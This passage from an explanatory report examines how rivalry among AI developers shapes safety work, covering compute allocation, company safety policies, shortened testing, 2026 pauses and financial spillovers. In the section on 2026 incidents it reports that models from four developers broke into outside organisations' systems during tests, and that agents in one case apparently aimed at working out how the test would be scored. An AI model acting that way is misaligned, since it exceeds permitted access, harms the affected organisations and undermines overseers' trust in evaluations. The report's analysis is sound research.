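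At Tarn, this drift might take two years. The testers reuse some results from the previous model because the new one is similar. Later they replace half of the human reviewers with a cheaper automated grader. Then the company starts signing up customers before the tests are complete. Each change is reasonable, but by the end Tarn tests far less than it used to, without anyone having decided that it should.

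Competition adds to the pressures to cut costs and to save effort. A rival's price cut raises the risk of bankruptcy, and a rival's launch gives staff more to do in less time. A monopoly would still drift toward less safe practices, because its managers also like lower costs and its staff like shorter hours. Rasmussen's account gives a reason to expect faster drift in a race, but doesn't estimate how much faster.

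Rasmussen wanted organisations to make the limit of safe operation visible, because campaigns for more caution have to work against constant pressure. A developer could do this by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many its testers find as the tests get shorter.

### How past success hides danger

Vaughan studied how people stop seeing a danger they once recognised. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hot gas escaped through a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing seven astronauts.

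Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights, but because every shuttle had returned safely, they came to treat the erosion as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. On the night before the launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather. By then, NASA had reversed the burden of proof, so they had to show that the launch was unsafe.

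The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still happen about 38% of the time. At the usual 95% level of confidence, they rule out only failure rates above about 12%. An AI developer learns even less from its past launches, because each new model is more capable than the last and may fail in new ways.

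Vaughan found that the people who approved the Challenger launch believed it was safe, whereas developers in formal models of AI races knowingly take risks. If managers at an AI developer also believe their decisions are safe, the threat of a larger fine may do little to change those decisions, because the managers don't think they are taking the risk that the fine would punish.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers are drifting in this way. When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm after launch, people gain confidence in both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests next time.

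The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of how competition can change decisions inside a company. After Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing updated an old design because this was faster and cheaper than developing a new aircraft. It added software to compensate for the larger engines, gradually gave that software more control over the aircraft, and let it rely on a single sensor. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the regulator. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, after the software responded to faulty sensor readings.

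The evidence about AI developers is much thinner. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has already shifted to those who argue for caution, as it did at NASA. But they support this partly with the Armstrong model, which contains no evidence about any real company. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in industries including oil, aviation and healthcare. Such studies help explain how organisations drift, but they can't show how many drift for decades without an accident.

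Barkett and colleagues accept that resignations and revised safety policies are also consistent with companies learning from experience. They suggest using the timing of policy changes to tell the difference. A company that is learning should revise its rules after it gets new safety information, while one that is normalising danger should loosen them after a rival makes a move.

### Can good organisation prevent accidents?

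Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody expects, which he called interactive complexity, and one failure quickly leads to another, which he called tight coupling. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing readings, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and the reactor core partially melted. Perrow thought extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

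Researchers in Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to prove him wrong. Aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers do dangerous, complicated work with very few accidents. The researchers called these *high-reliability organisations* and credited their record to leaders who put safety before output, along with spare staff and equipment, constant training, and rules that let junior people stop an operation.

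Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than he had expected and judged that they supported Perrow's theory. High-reliability researchers could reply that none of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

For an AI developer, coupling depends partly on how it releases a model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. Complexity is growing as developers give more work to AI agents, because no manager can foresee how tens of thousands of agents will interact. About 30,000 were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic screened more than a billion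 of their decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

High-reliability organisations need spare people, spare time and leaders who accept lower output. A navy can stop flights from an aircraft carrier for an afternoon without losing customers, but a developer that pauses its work might lose some. If La Porte and Roberts are right, competition is dangerous because it removes this slack, and developers could reduce the danger by restoring it. If Perrow is right, slack helps less, and developers would have to build simpler systems or leave some unbuilt.

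### Where the comparison with rockets and reactors fails

NASA was a public agency, and the company that ran Three Mile Island was a regulated utility. Both faced pressure over schedules or costs, but neither accident shows the effects of commercial rivalry, so the Boeing case is a closer example.

Engineers could also take an O-ring out of a recovered booster and measure the erosion. AI developers have no comparable way to measure most of the behaviour that worries them, and they often can't tell a warning sign from an ordinary error. They also lack long-established rules, so a careless habit can become standard practice before anyone recognises it as a deviation.

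Other differences favour AI developers. They can repeat a test thousands of times, release a model to a few customers first, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. They also employ many people who have studied these risks, some of whom publish what they find. Barkett and colleagues think that awareness of the risks isn't enough if the same people remain under the same pressure, but concede that this is hard to verify. One disadvantage is that a model, unlike an O-ring, has to withstand people who deliberately search for its flaws.

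Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside argued more generally in 2023 that AI races and poor organisation are separate sources of catastrophic risk that make each other worse. A company in a race might spend less on information security, for example, and let someone steal a dangerous model. A team under pressure might also mistake work that makes models generally more capable for safety work. The company would then develop dangerous models sooner while recording more spending on safety.

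### A worked example of a compute budget

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve customers, 35 for research and 5 for safety. Customer demand then rises by 20%, to 72 units, and the developer can't get more chips. That leaves 28 units for research and safety, which previously used 40. If the developer cuts both by the same 30%, safety falls from 5 units to 3.5.

If demand rises by a fraction g, safety gets

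5 × (40 − 60g)/40 = 5(1 − 1.5g).

Each 1% rise in customer demand for compute cuts the compute available for safety by 1.5%. The percentage cut is larger than the rise because customers already use more than half of the compute.

| Use | Before | Cuts in proportion | Safety protected | Research comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 60 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Research | 35 | 24.5 | 23 | 28 |
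| Safety | 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |

In a race, the cuts to safety might be more than proportional. If managers protect research because a rival is catching up, safety gets nothing. Even a 5% rise in demand would then reduce safety's allocation from 5 units to 2.

Protecting safety work takes little compute from research by comparison. If the developer reserves 5% of its compute for safety before dividing up the rest, research gets 23 units instead of 24.5, a loss of about 6%. The reservation helps only if the developer defines safety work strictly and provides chips that are fast enough and available when the safety team needs them.

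The public's loss from a smaller safety budget is uncertain. Gan assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. On that assumption, cutting the share from 5% to 3.5% slows learning about safety by only about 8%. Proportional cuts also reduce research, which may delay the next model. But the loss could be much greater if the missing 1.5 units of compute were needed for the one test that would have found a serious flaw.

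### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people less than a year later.

Six anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more between meetings, but its leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious projects. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In April 2026, Tech Brew relayed a report in the *New Yorker* that the team got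 only about 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say exactly how far OpenAI fell short. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge also covered a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its compute grew at that rate, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total a year later, and about 2% after two years. If the pledge meant 5% each year, the team's share after one year would be 1.7%, which is within the range Tech Brew relayed.

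That is a generous reading of the pledge, and probably few people who heard "20%" in 2023 understood it that way. Under any reading, OpenAI disbanded the team with more than three of the four years left.

It is less clear that competition was the cause. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, when Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Rival products may have made chips more valuable elsewhere in the company, but internal politics also affected who got them.

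OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into its wider research group. Critics took this as a sign that safety mattered less, but Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the move could help. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model may discover problems earlier. But without a separate budget, the safety researchers have no set resources to defend, and outsiders can't check how much the company devotes to safety.

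### What companies disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12%. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the figures may be low. Anthropic also said that some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

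These percentages leave out the compute that serves customers, so they aren't comparable with the 5% in the worked example. In that example, safety gets 5 of the 40 units that don't serve customers, or 12.5%. If Anthropic divided its compute between customers and research in the same way, its 6% would be 2.4 units.

Safety work can also get more compute even as its share of the total falls. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You. If a company's compute budget quadruples in a year, safety's share can halve while the compute it receives doubles. Whether that increase is enough depends on how quickly the danger grows.

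OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This doesn't fulfill the 2023 pledge, which was also for 20%, because monitoring means watching AI systems as they work, while the Superalignment team studied how to control future ones. If the same overhead applied to the 35 units of research in the worked example, monitoring would take 7 units, more than the whole safety budget.

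Companies' figures for how much compute they spend on safety can be compared only if they use the same definitions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute, and that they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. In the paper's invented example, 4% of a company's compute goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities and another 4% to programs that check for misuse. The company could truthfully report its safety share as either 4% or 8%, depending on whether it counts both.

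The number of staff working on safety is no clearer. A March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. It counted 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. xAI didn't respond, and the other three companies called the estimate too low but didn't give a better one. Anthropic said that safety work was part of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company was a serious undercount.

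*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects when it delayed its next model in November. The company had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. He had evidently decided that Anthropic could accept losing some of that time, and he can also move the staff back.

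## What does the record show about competition and safety at AI companies?

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have written policies under which their own safety requirements can change in response to a rival's conduct. These policies are the most direct evidence that competition affects safety effort. The evidence that competition has shortened tests or caused accidents is much weaker. Both companies also slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026 despite having close rivals.

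### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could kill or seriously injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with a "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

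If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It promises to do so only after confirming the release and judging that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release can make OpenAI's safeguards less useful. Suppose the chance of a disastrous attack is 1% a year without AI (the figures here are invented). An OpenAI model would raise it to 3% without safeguards and to 1.1% with them, so the safeguards prevent almost two percentage points of risk. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, the chance rises to 3% whatever OpenAI does, because criminals can use the rival's model.

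This reasoning makes sense for each company separately, but it lets the least careful developer weaken the others' safeguards. If a rival blocks half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%, the last condition would let OpenAI reduce its rate to just over half. The rival couldn't then use the same clause to reduce its own rate, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The clause therefore shouldn't cause an endless series of cuts, though a careless newcomer could start another round. How far OpenAI could weaken its safeguards depends mainly on what counts as a meaningful increase in risk, which OpenAI decides itself.

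OpenAI also takes rivals into account in a less conspicuous way. Before a launch, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. It considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the danger that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI doesn't attach the clause's conditions to this assessment, so in principle a rival's weak safeguards could make a launch look acceptable without any public announcement.

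OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortened the clause to "we may adjust our requirements", followed by the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI. The clause may be changed or removed, because OpenAI started rewriting the framework in August 2026 after a security incident, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it would make its safeguards tougher.

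### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic initially made a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Even then, the wording gave the company a little leeway. PC Gamer quotes its statement that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more direct, describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

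The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February drops that commitment. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to delay models in some situations, which depend on its competitors.

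| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is about to have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it does so |
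| A competitor adopts a much better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when several developers are close together and some of them have weak safeguards. Yet the Armstrong model, described earlier, predicts that developers take the least care in close races. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, according to its update log (Anthropic, 2026). By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Outsiders can't hold the company to this statement of intent as they could to the old pledge.

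Anthropic's main reason for the change is what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

Whether a pause by Anthropic alone would reduce the risk of disaster depends on how much it would change the rivals' behaviour. Suppose Anthropic has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and each of two rivals has a 2% chance, for a total of about 5%. If Anthropic stops, its own 1% disappears, so the total falls unless the rivals become less careful and their risk rises to 2.5% each or more. At 2.3% each, the total would be 4.6%, and at 2.7% it would be 5.4%. Anthropic describes the effect without estimating its size, so it has shown only that a lone pause could increase the total risk.

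Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because of what it expected rivals to do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition was not the only reason, however. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three others:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies to act.
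- The US government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of AI safety.
- The company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

The last of these would apply even to a monopoly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that blaming competitive pressure "oversimplifies the situation" but "doesn't seem wrong", which seems fair.

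How much the change matters depends partly on how firm the old promise was. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding on the company. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that at least some staff presented the pledge as more than an aspiration.

Rivalry can also spread good practice. Anthropic had hoped that its 2023 policy would start a "race to the top", and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also copied its filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic is judging its own influence, so it may overstate it. Still, its competitors adopted these measures voluntarily, which is hard to explain if competition only weakens safety.

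### Have developers shortened their tests?

In April 2025, The Decoder relayed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's framework from the same month offers a partial explanation. The company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still carry out slower investigations, called "deep dives".

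A shorter review can be as good as a longer one, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. But the quick tests may miss some dangerous abilities. If they miss one in ten, and experts investigate only the models that the tests flag, the experts will never examine that tenth, however thorough they are. OpenAI reduces this problem by ordering some deep dives to check the automated tests themselves, but the protection depends on how often it does so.

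OpenAI attributes the faster releases to technical progress. This makes more frequent releases possible but doesn't explain why a company chooses to make them. Competition for customers is a plausible reason, though OpenAI doesn't give this reason in its published explanation.

Anthropic's experience shows that staff can be in a hurry for reasons other than competition. Its original policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late. It had also left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model write out its reasoning, or giving it several attempts and counting the best one.

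Omissions like these can make a model look much safer than it is. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, a tester who lets it try 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success, compared with 5% for a tester who lets it try once. A determined criminal can also try 20 times. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but it extended the testing interval set by its own safety policy to six months, because the shorter one had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

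Some tests are too slow for the pace of development. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because newer and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A nine-month trial would be useful to a developer that released a model every two years, but if a developer releases one every three months, the results mostly apply to an old model.

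Reorganisations are harder still to interpret. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Even if both sides agreed on what had changed, we still wouldn't know whether OpenAI tests less.

### What companies admit to

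Researchers can compare companies more systematically by reading what they publish. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, including an annual report from each, to check whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks. The sample included the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. An AI model first classified the documents, and people reviewed every result. The researchers invited 173 companies to correct mistakes or supply missing documents, but only 16 responded.

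Almost no company acknowledged the danger of racing at the expense of safety, though the experts in the Delphi survey described earlier put it among the most severe risks. Those experts also said developers of general-purpose AI were among those most responsible for dealing with AI risks. Of the developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination by AI systems, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

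A company may manage a risk without mentioning it in its annual report, and its lawyers have good reason to keep it from announcing that competition makes its products less safe. Companies do write about competition as a threat to themselves. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of US annual filings in which companies mostly discussed AI in terms of legal and competitive concerns. Investors expect to read about a rival that might take a company's customers, while the danger that the same rivalry creates for outsiders is an externality.

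The sample also omits several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, because they weren't publicly traded when the researchers drew it. Both are more open on this subject than the companies in the sample. Each uses the phrase "race to the bottom" in its safety policy and says it wants to avoid one.

The study therefore measures candour better than conduct. It can't show whether a company that acknowledges more risks also tests its models for longer.

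### The incidents of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, four developers disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during testing. The table is based on a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

| Date reported | Developer | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, an AI start-up |
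| 30 July | Anthropic | Three, which it didn't name |
| 5 August | Meta | One company |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies |

The companies' explanations are mostly technical. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during tests run by an outside firm, Irregular. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) also attributes Anthropic's incidents to misconfigured tests. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety assumptions hadn't been strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

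METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face case and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test would be scored. This conclusion about the agents' behaviour is little evidence of how OpenAI planned the test or how much time it gave its staff to prepare.

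None of these explanations includes haste or a competitor as a cause. This is only weak evidence against a role for competition, because an engineer who finds a wrong setting can stop there without asking why nobody checked it. To learn whether competition contributed, an investigator would need to know who chose the test date, whether anyone asked for more time, and whether the team skipped a check it normally did.

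The number of incidents is a poor measure of carelessness, because these incidents happened while companies were testing how dangerous their models were. A developer that never tested its models' hacking ability would have had no such incidents. Similar failures at four rivals could mean that competition made all of them careless, or that all four had built models that nobody yet knew how to contain.

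Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, which suggests that nobody had noticed them at the time. Google disclosed its May incidents only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. Weak monitoring or a wish to avoid embarrassment could explain such delays even without competition between companies. In another case, involving attempts to hack a Canadian government website, the research lab Transluce noticed similarities to OpenAI's agents but wouldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

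### Pauses, delays and a shelved model

Competition does not always prevent a developer from slowing down voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

OpenAI took a two-week pause from the trial-and-error training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a stricter standard. Amelia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety research, said the work would wait for as long as that took. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company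 also moved resources to safety.

OpenAI's existing policy may have contributed to the interruption. The company had promised in 2025 to halt development of any model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. The policy allows weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, but it also gave staff grounds to stop. The interruption was short. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

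On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. This is stronger evidence than the August pause because the model was close to release and OpenAI gave up sales as well as time.

In an essay that September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that the whole industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If he is right, companies can be trusted to stop when they find a problem, but Amodei worries about companies that don't look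 for problems or that find them and carry on.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, or a quarter of a six-month one.

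The delay was also only partial. Anthropic continued smaller research projects, which will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Amodei warned that he would extend the delay if the company hadn't made enough progress on security by January. By then it had fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems and begun training sensitive models on isolated computers. Fixing so many weaknesses is impressive, but it also shows how much work was outstanding at a company known for caution.

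These decisions show that developers can slow down in a close race. Competition may still have shortened the pauses, since nobody knows how long they would have lasted without rivals. Delaying was also relatively easy for Anthropic because OpenAI, its closest competitor, had just shelved a model, and Anthropic had raised about $81 billion by selling shares on 19 November. A developer with less cash, or with a rival about to launch, might have decided differently.

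Even during OpenAI's pause, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of the urgency of preparing for similar advances by other developers. He saw the existence of rivals as a reason to improve safety quickly, though another manager could use it to argue for a faster launch.

### How to tell competition from other causes

Competition, simple error, immature methods and lack of money can all lead to a badly tested model. They should leave different traces, though.

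| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to launch, and recovers when rivals slow down | Policy clauses about rivals, and reports of shorter reviews at OpenAI |
| Simple error | Similar mistakes in projects with no deadline | Meta's misconfigured test |
| Immature methods | Inconclusive results even when testers have plenty of time | Anthropic's biology tests |
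| Lack of money | More testing after a company raises funds | Anthropic's delay, days after it sold shares |

The last entry is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic postponed training that it would otherwise have started in November, so it may have decided to do so before it received the money from the share sale. The company had also already been spending billions of dollars on compute, so a shortage of money was probably not what limited its safety work.

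The causes can also act together. A team in a hurry makes more mistakes, and a company with immature tests has less evidence to challenge a manager who wants to launch. Because both error and competition can contribute to an incident, the useful question is how much less likely the error would have been if the company had faced no rival.

The timing test that Barkett and colleagues propose could help answer this question. By that test, OpenAI's tightening in August 2026 looks like learning rather than a response to a rival, since it followed an incident and new evidence about Astra. Anthropic's new policy in February is harder to classify, because the company had learned that its own tests were ambiguous but also expected rivals to press ahead. Anthropic's delay in November followed neither an incident nor any obvious move by a competitor.

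A comparison between companies would be more convincing. Suppose that developer A usually tests its models for twelve weeks, but tests for only eight after a rival announces a similar product. In the same period, developer B, which sells to different customers and isn't affected by the announcement, cuts its tests from twelve weeks to ten because of faster software that both companies have started using. Competition would then explain about two of the four weeks A cut, and the software the other two. Someone who looked only at A might blame the rival for all four.

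Researchers would also have to check whether the shorter tests found fewer flaws. If eight weeks of automated tests find as many flaws as twelve weeks of manual ones, A has saved time without giving up any safety.

To measure how much competition affects safety decisions, a study would need the start and end dates of tests, a record of who asked for more time, and the dates on which managers learned of rivals' plans. Developers rarely publish any of this. There are also only a handful of leading companies, so a few unusual launches could distort the result. The available evidence makes it likely that competition affects safety decisions, especially in written policy, but it isn't enough to estimate the size of the effect.

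### When talk of a race is itself a tactic

Much of the evidence that competition limits safety comes from the companies themselves, and they may benefit from saying so. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that since the mid-2010s US companies have invoked an AI arms race with China to resist regulation. Anyone who asks for accountability can then be accused of helping a foreign rival.

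The institute lists three proposals that opponents fought with this argument: a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of competition laws aimed at technology companies, and a broad bill on AI accountability. It argues that companies have more recently used the race to argue for subsidies and other government help as well as lighter rules. OpenAI, for example, has described the freedom to train on copyrighted work as a matter of national security.

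These cases show that companies and their allies used the argument, but not that it decided the fate of the bills. The race can also cost companies money. Nvidia and Oracle have objected strongly to export controls that the US government justified partly by competition with China. And the claim that companies are in a race can be true even if it is convenient for them. Developers have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power, which suggests that the race is more than a lobbying argument.

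The argument is also about rivalry between countries, which is different from competition for customers. A US law that applied equally to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not put any of them at a disadvantage to the others, though it might still help a Chinese developer. A company that answers a proposal for such a law by pointing to China has therefore changed the subject from commercial to national competition.

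Amodei's November essay only partly fits the institute's account. He rejected a complete halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also asked for mandatory testing and more regulation. People can cite the race to build AI when arguing for rules as well as against them, so readers have to judge each use of the argument by what the speaker is asking for.

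AI Now's criticism gives a reason to discount some of the evidence. When a company cites its rivals to justify weakening a promise, as Anthropic did in February, it has an interest in that explanation. Remarks that serve no such purpose deserve more weight. For example, Anthropic warns in the same policy that its safety goals can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and gives this as a reason to publish the goals, so that staff will find them harder to neglect.

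Talk of an unstoppable race may also help create one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, expectations alone can determine whether two developers race or slow down when the danger is moderate. Executives who keep saying their rivals will never slow down make a race more likely, whether or not they believe it. A public delay can have the opposite effect if the company gives something up by delaying and rivals can check that the delay is real.

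## How could trouble at one company spread through the sector and beyond?

Trouble at one AI company can spread to companies that lend to it, sell to it or depend on its services. The financial links are the best documented, because central banks publish figures on the borrowing behind data centres and Nvidia discloses the debts it has guaranteed. Many businesses also rely on the same few models and cloud providers, and some buy from a supplier that competes with them. There is good evidence that companies are exposed in these ways, but no known case of a failing AI developer damaging a whole economy.

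### When a developer can't pay its rent

Developers rent many of their data centres. The owners often borrow to build them and repay their lenders from the rent, so a developer that stopped paying rent could leave an owner unable to repay its debt.

Suppose a data-centre firm earns half its income from one developer, and its income is 1.3 times its debt payments, a ratio lenders call *coverage*. Then the developer runs short of money, perhaps because of weak sales or a large copyright settlement. If the developer pays the firm 40% less, the firm loses 20% of its income, and coverage falls to 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the developer pays 50% less, coverage falls to 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975, and the firm can't meet its debt payments from income. It has to use its savings, borrow more or miss a payment.

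If the developer provides a share s of the firm's income and cuts its payments by a fraction c, coverage falls to 1.3(1 − sc). The table shows how much income from other customers helps.

| Cut in the developer's payments | Coverage if the developer provides 30% of income | Coverage at 50% | Coverage at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| 40% | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1.11 | 0.975 | 0.78 |
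| 100% | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Income here means what is left after running costs, and the example assumes that those costs fall along with the rent, which they may not. Suppose the firm collects $200 million in rent, spends $70 million on running its halls and owes its lenders $100 million. If the developer provides half the rent and pays 40% less, the firm collects only $160 million. With the same running costs it has $90 million left, so coverage is 0.9 instead of 1.04. If the loan contract requires coverage of at least 1.2, even a mild cut in rent could also let lenders demand higher interest or early repayment before the firm runs short of money to repay them.

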